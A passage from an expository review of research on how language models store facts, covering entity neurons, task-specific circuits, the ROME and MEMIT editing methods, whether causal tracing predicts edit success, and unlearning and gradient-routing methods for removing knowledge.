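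In the last four models, the candidate cells were also spread over more layers and usually lay deeper. In OLMo-7B, suppressing the Obama cell also damaged recall of facts about Trump. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top cell as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, but the newer Qwen3-8B showed weaker effects. Strong entity cells may therefore be specific to one model and its close relatives. The study tested only popular entities, so it is unclear whether obscure ones have such cells.

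### One fact, several tasks

A model can also be tested on the same fact with different tasks. It can name the capital of France, pick it from a list, or judge whether *The capital city of France is Paris* is true. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) investigated whether a model relies on the same parts for a given fact in all these tasks.

They studied OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using facts about five relations, such as countries and their capitals. For each combination of fact and task, they trained a mask that selects some of the model's attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Training rewarded small selections that passed three tests:

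- Necessity: setting the selected parts to zero should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance.
- Sufficiency: after placeholder letters replace *France* in the question, restoring the selected parts' normal activations should bring *Paris* back.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task.

They then tested the masks on wordings not used in training. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, zeroing the selected parts lowered accuracy on the intended fact and task by 29 to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy changed by at most 8% for the same fact in other tasks and for other facts in the same task. Restoring the parts recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Results were similar for other relations and models.

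The researchers had forbidden the masks for different tasks to share parts. Without this rule, the masks for the same fact in two different tasks still overlapped by only 0.05 on average, measured as the number of neurons in both masks divided by the number in either. Random sets of neurons from the same layers overlapped by 0.004.

Elhelo and colleagues found a second kind of evidence by following 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. If all tasks used one store, a fact that the model knew in one task should also appear in any other task the model could already do. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the fact did not appear by the expected checkpoint. This is limited evidence of separate storage, because the study counted a task as learned once the model got a quarter of the facts right, so some failures could come from poor command of the task.

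The masks also affected step-by-step reasoning differently from direct answers. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for the task being tested lowered direct accuracy by 20 to 72% but accuracy after reasoning by only 12 to 30%. Removing the most damaging of the other tasks' parts lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% but accuracy after reasoning by 11 to 31%. Reasoning seems to give the model other ways to retrieve the fact, which it then depends on.

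Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a single store with a separate reading mechanism for each task. Damage to the store should harm a fact in every task, and damage to a reading mechanism should harm every fact in its task, but the masks had neither effect. However, training penalised any mask that had either effect, so it would have steered the masks away from a shared store. The results can therefore show that unshared parts exist, but they cannot rule out shared ones.

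Neurons can also pass all three tests for one task when the two tasks share many neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 when the model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. The open question weights these activations by 3, 1 and 1, the true-or-false task weights them by 1, 1 and 3, and each task succeeds if its weighted sum is at least 3. Removing the first neuron leaves 2 for the open question, which fails, and 4 for the true-or-false task, which succeeds. Removing all three and restoring only the first gives 3 and 1, so only the open question succeeds. The first neuron therefore passes every test for the open question, and the third passes every test for the true-or-false task, although both tasks use all three neurons. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute to a fact in ways their masks do not capture.

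### One way in, many places behind it

A model could contain both entity cells and task-specific parts, using a shared neuron to recognise the subject and different later parts to answer each kind of question. This would explain why one study found a single neuron that works for many questions about Obama while the other found separate parts for each task. The specificity test would exclude an entity cell, because suppressing it should damage a fact in every task. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as giving access to "distributed factual circuits".

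Experiments on the Obama cell alone cannot show whether the facts it retrieves are stored in one later neuron or spread across many. Suppose the cell writes a vector *e* to the residual stream, and 100 later neurons each add 0.05 to the score of *Michelle* when they receive both *e* and a question about marriage. Silencing the cell removes all 5 points, and injecting it after *X* restores them, but removing one of the later neurons lowers the score by only 0.05. The experiments on the cell would give the same results if a single later neuron added all 5 points.

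The entity cell's own output vector has thousands of numbers, so it might also contain some of the facts. The tracing experiments suggest otherwise for GPT-2 XL, where restoring the lowest layers helped little while the later feed-forward outputs at the subject stayed frozen. Freezing those outputs in Qwen2.5-7B while injecting an entity cell would show whether the cell depends on later blocks in the same way.

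Giving every fact its own neurons would also be inefficient. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct a feed-forward block with three neurons for each pair of a subject and a possible answer. With 100 subjects and 100 answers, it needs 30,000 neurons, even if there are only ten relations, and so 1,000 facts. They point out that if the vectors for words may overlap, the number of weights can grow almost in proportion to the number of facts. Using one neuron for each well-known entity takes far fewer neurons than using separate ones for everything the model knows about it.

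## Whether location helps to edit or remove knowledge

If a fact is stored in known weights, an engineer should be able to change or delete it there. Researchers can therefore use editing to test methods for finding facts, such as causal tracing and the search for knowledge neurons. If the methods work, edits to the weights they select should succeed more often than edits to other weights.

### Writing one fact into a matrix

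Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes the second matrix *W* of one middle feed-forward block. They had described this matrix as a memory that maps a key *k* to a value *v*, so that *Wk* = *v*. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key *k*∗ that stands for the Space Needle and a value *v*∗ that leads the model to answer *Paris*.

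To get the key, ROME runs the model on short random texts that each end with the name *Space Needle* and averages the block's inner activations at the last token of the name. To get the value, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the block's output at that token until the model completes the prompt with *Paris*.

A left-to-right model computes the same key for the Space Needle whether the rest of the sentence is about its city or its height, because it has not yet read the rest. The new value therefore replaces everything the block contributes about the Space Needle. To limit the damage, ROME penalises values that change what the model predicts after *Space Needle is a*. This should preserve the fact that it is a tower, but it does not directly protect facts about its height or age.

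ROME then changes the matrix to

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix *C* = *KKᵀ*, which summarises the keys *K* already in use. It records how active each neuron usually is and which neurons are active together. *Λ* is a column of numbers and (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a full matrix of rank one. The edit changes only one weight matrix, but it can alter all of that matrix's roughly 10 million weights.

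Multiplying the new matrix by any key *k* shows what the edit does to other subjects:

*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *c*(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗), where *c* = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗

For the Space Needle's own key, *c* is 1, so the output is exactly *v*∗. Of all matrices with *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗, this one changes the outputs for the existing keys least, measured by total squared change.

Suppose the block has two neurons. The first is active for almost every word and the second for very few, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *k*∗ is (1, 1), then *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is (0.01, 1), and the edit relies almost entirely on the second neuron. A word with the key (1, 0) gets only 1% of the change, compared with 50% if *C* were left out of the formula. But a similar landmark with the key (1, 0.8) gets 80% of the change, so the model may place it in Paris too.

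Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to insert into a model. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer, original prompt | New answer, rephrased prompt | Right answer, similar subjects |
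|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the answers. ROME did well in all three tests, but its edits work in only one direction. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a famous landmark in Seattle.

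ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that facts are stored there.

### Spreading the change over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, which changes several feed-forward blocks. They used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

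For each fact, MEMIT finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer and measures its gap from the current state. It assigns one sixth of the gap to layer 3, one fifth of what remains to layer 4, one quarter of what then remains to layer 5, and so on up to layer 8. If every layer makes its full change, each closes one sixth of the original gap. MEMIT reruns the model after changing each layer because an edit to one block changes the inputs to every higher block, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) points out.

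Within a layer, MEMIT adds

*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, those of *R* are the desired changes in output, and *C*₀ is a weighted version of ROME's *C*. ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances new associations against old ones. For a single fact with key *k* and *s* = *k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*, the layer writes only *s*/(1 + *s*) of the change it should. If *s* is 4, for example, it writes 80%, and the later layers make up some of the rest.

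MEMIT can spread a new fact over six layers, and ROME can store one in a single layer. MEMIT's success does not show that the model originally spread its facts over the same six layers.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

In the ROME experiments, the average results of tracing and editing agreed. Both averages could peak in the middle layers even if the best layer for tracing a particular fact was unrelated to the best layer for editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the two fact by fact.

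They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one through the feed-forward blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers between the first and the last, and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

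For many facts, the largest tracing effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, averaged a rewrite score of 99%. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

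Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer and tracing explained. The layer alone explained 94.7%, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

These percentages should be read with some caution. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. When nearly all the other edits succeed, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, including rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and with another dataset, model and method of locating facts.

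They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. For the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, the original task was to make the model answer *Sweden*. The variants were:

- Tracing reversal: make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the university's name.
- Fact erasure: make *Spain* less likely.
- Fact amplification: make *Spain* more likely.
- Fact forcing: make the model answer *Spain* even when noise hides the name.

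They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, one at a single layer and one at five neighbouring layers. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it uses the same noisy input as tracing.

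### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The fact-forcing result fits this view, because tracing predicted edit success best when both methods used noisy input. Even then the prediction was weak, so the difference in input cannot be the whole explanation.

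They also suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Suppose the blocks in layers 5 to 9 each add 2 to the score of *Seattle*, giving it 10, and an edit to layer 15 adds 12 to the score of *Paris*. The model answers *Paris*, although the original contributions to *Seattle* are still there. Tracing the original fact correctly points to layers 5 to 9, but editing layer 15 still works. ROME is well suited to overriding other layers because it adjusts *v*∗ until the new answer outscores the alternatives, whatever the rest of the model contributes. The translation experiments with extreme neuron values had a similar weakness.

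Editing a fact can work at many layers only if later layers can read the fact wherever it enters the residual stream. Hase and colleagues would find this surprising, since changing the order of layers can badly damage a Transformer. However, in the skipping and swapping experiments described earlier, middle layers tolerated small changes of order quite well, so later layers may often be able to use information that arrives earlier or later than usual.

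A third explanation is that each fact is spread over many layers, and tracing identifies only some of them. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where MEMIT and fine-tuning could edit all the layers involved. The results were nearly identical, so spread alone does not explain the mismatch. It also does not explain how an edit to one layer can override the fact stored in the others.

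An edit can also succeed at the erasure task by overriding knowledge rather than removing it. If the edit lowers the score of *Spain* by cancelling the contributions of other layers, the model stops giving the answer, but the weights that produced it are unchanged.

### Side effects and repeated edits

Edits that each do little harm can do a lot of harm together. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1% of a full edit, in a random direction. After 10,000 edits, the combined shift is about √10,000 × 1%, or as large as a full edit. ROME's *C* is also computed from ordinary text, so it does not specifically protect earlier edits from later ones.

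When Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Its accuracy on the edited facts was 21.0%, lower than the 26.4% before any edits. With MEMIT, accuracy was 96.7% on the edited facts, 89.7% when the question was rephrased and 26.6% on unrelated facts. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of using several layers, because MEMIT also made all its edits in one batch. Ordinary fine-tuning, also applied only once, reached 69.6% on the edited facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) attributes MEMIT's larger capacity to spreading the edits over several layers, but large numbers of edits can still make a model forget.

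AlphaEdit, a 2025 successor to these methods, is designed to prevent side effects by removing any part of an update that would affect a chosen set of facts to be preserved. In the two-neuron example, protecting the key (1, 0) would leave only changes that act through the second neuron. Side effects are harder to prevent when the facts to change and the facts to keep have similar keys. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEdit to make models forget the personal details of some invented people and remember those of others. Stronger settings damaged the models' knowledge of both groups almost equally.

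The amount of damage also depends on how the model represents the facts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and removal methods the same and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, removal did less damage to the knowledge meant to be kept in models whose unwanted knowledge shared less structure with the rest. Two facts can therefore be hard to separate even if an engineer knows exactly which weights hold them.

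### Does removed knowledge come back?

Unlearning means removing information from a trained model, for example because it is private or dangerous. Here it matters much more whether an intervention erases the information or only overrides it. A model may stop giving an answer in the usual test but give it again when the question is reworded or after a little more training.

Many methods update only the parts of a model that seem important. *SIMU* (2025) describes versions that select layers, weights or individual neurons. It notes that most of the experiments used masked models such as BERT, so it is unclear how well the methods apply to left-to-right models.

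Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared several ways of choosing which parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to edit. One task was to change the sport that a model associates with particular athletes. They fine-tuned only the selected parts, and selected about the same number of weights with each of the main methods.

Causal tracing selects parts of the model by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the feed-forward blocks that first add an athlete's sport to the model's representation of the athlete. They trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest, similar to the earlier idea of locating grammar by the gain at each layer. When facts had too many possible answers to train a probe, they measured which feed-forward blocks influenced the answer through the later parts that extract it.

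Edits to these lookup layers were more robust than edits to layers chosen by tracing or to the whole model. The old answer was harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. When Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the correct sports of half the athletes, it recovered the sports of the other half more slowly or not at all. Probing also showed that the intermediate activations had changed to match the new answer. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

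This is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the answer. Many locations may work for changing the answer, but fewer may work for preventing the old one from returning. Guo and colleagues suspect that tracing favours the later parts of the model, which extract and format a fact, and that changing those parts leaves the fact available to others. But they found the lookup layers by hand, using a different procedure for each dataset, so their method may be hard to apply to knowledge that nobody has already studied.

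Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so these studies could not check whether they had found the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and colleagues solved this by choosing the weights before the model learned the facts. They continued training two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) on ordinary text mixed with profiles of invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and allowed each group to update only its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Ordinary text could update all the weights.

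They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups, and scored each unlearning method by the probability that a weight from the right set showed a larger or more revealing change than a weight from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, none of the existing methods did much better than chance. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It trains the model against the unwanted answers without choosing a location, and it also suppressed those answers best.

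For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues let a simple unlearning method change only the correct set of weights. It made the model forget the addresses about as well as SimNPO did, with less damage to the model's general ability. They then briefly trained each model to answer questions about other people and counted how many forgotten addresses came back in 200 attempts per person. Many came back with AlphaEdit and with MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. Fewer came back with SimNPO, and the fewest with the method limited to the correct weights.

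SimNPO was an exception for phone numbers and driver's licences, where it resisted this attack as well as the informed method did. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, though it did badly elsewhere. AlphaEdit had removed the least information before the attack, so some of what the attack extracted had never been removed.

The low scores for finding the weights may also be partly due to how the information was planted. A random 5% of individual weights does not correspond to any layer, head or neuron, so methods that choose whole parts could not have found it exactly. Scores did not improve when they were calculated only within the parts those methods chose, but ordinary training might still produce patterns that are easier to find. According to Boglioni and colleagues, a 2025 study of ordinary models by Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues also found that targeting weights selected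 by localisation methods does not explain successful unlearning.

### Choosing the location before training

If finding the right weights afterwards is so difficult, a developer can try to decide the location in advance. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these gradients depending on the text. For an activation *a* and a mask *m*, they pass on

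*x* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but transmits no gradient. The next layer therefore always receives *a*. With *m* = 1 the gradient passes normally, and with *m* = 0 it does not pass at all. Unlike the masks that set activations to zero, this one does not change the model's prediction for the text, only what the model learns from it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the word *California* to the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The vectors for *Oregon*, *Texas* and *Sacramento* also became aligned with this coordinate, although their gradients were not routed there. Adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California.

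One way to remove knowledge is to add extra neurons to some layers, route the unwanted text to them during training, and delete them afterwards. A few steps of training on other text then repair the damage from the deletion. One test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests or trees. When all of these stories were labelled, leaving them out of the training data produced the model most resistant to retraining. When some were missed, routing worked better than leaving out the labelled ones. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

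Routing can still work when some labels are missing because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates features in the extra neurons that also help predict the unlabelled ones. Since those features already reduce the error, the rest of the network is less likely to learn them again.

A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, shows the drawbacks of deletion more clearly. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as *virus* and *vaccine*, to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the correct words, so higher numbers mean worse predictions.

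| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining on two virology texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons initially worsened the model's predictions on general text more than on virology texts, so the neurons were not dedicated to virology alone. The damage became selective only after further training, when perplexity was about 20% higher than before deletion on virology texts and 3% higher on general text. The increase on virology texts was almost as large when the 20 routed words were excluded from the calculation.

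Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed from this method, also trains the rest of the model to work without the dedicated weights. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. What the model did with a text depended on its label:

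| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only those reserved for biology |
| Labelled as another subject | All except those reserved for biology | All except those reserved for biology |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

At the same performance on general text, setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data. It also did better than leaving out articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment together. The method needed 5 to 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on general text.

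Shilov and colleagues then retrained the model on biology to see how fast the knowledge returned. The model took 350 steps to reach the level of a model trained on everything, as did a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. After RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its representations of unwanted text, the knowledge returned in only 50 steps. This suggests that masking had kept most of the knowledge out of the remaining weights, while RMU had mainly made it inaccessible.

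In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled Spanish text leaked into the parts of the network that were not deleted. After deletion, a model trained with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, or 0.7% as many. The leak became smaller as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, all of these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could still perform dangerous tasks.

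Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes to localise by penalty instead of by mask. The proposal divides the positions in a text into blocks by meaning, and adds to the training error the term

Σ *α*ᵢ(‖*W*(*Q*, *i*)‖ + ‖*W*(*K*, *i*)‖)

where the two matrices contain the query and key weights of an attention head that belong to block *i*. A large *α* should push all the weights for a block to zero unless the head really needs them, so that each head attends to only one block. Diederich calls *α* a "locality dial", since a developer could turn it up for a model that has to be easy to audit and down for one that has to generalise. Nothing is deleted afterwards.

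This work contains theorems but no experiments, so it is unknown how much its method would reduce a model's general ability. Much of the localisation is also built into the theorems' assumptions. One assumption is that the keys in the right block match a query better than all competing keys by a fixed margin, which by itself makes attention concentrate on that block. A standard Transformer also uses the same query and key matrices at every position, so its design would have to change before separate blocks of positions could have their own weights. Weight-sparse training, by contrast, has produced working models with more localised circuits, though it requires a lot of compute.

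The success of gradient masking does not show that ordinary training localises knowledge. When labelled biology articles can change only the reserved weights, whatever the model learns from them must be stored there, and reserving different weights would have put it elsewhere. The models in *LACUNA* memorised personal details in six separate random sets of weights, which suggests that many locations can hold such details. Ordinary training does not restrict which weights change, so the same details could end up in any or all of these sets.

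Absorption comes closest to localisation without a rule, because training on unlabelled text can change every weight, but the model still mostly uses the reserved weights for that text. This begins only after training on labelled text has filled those weights with useful features. To test ordinary training, a researcher could train the same model without masks, use the best available search to choose the same number of neurons to delete, and compare how quickly the two models relearn biology.
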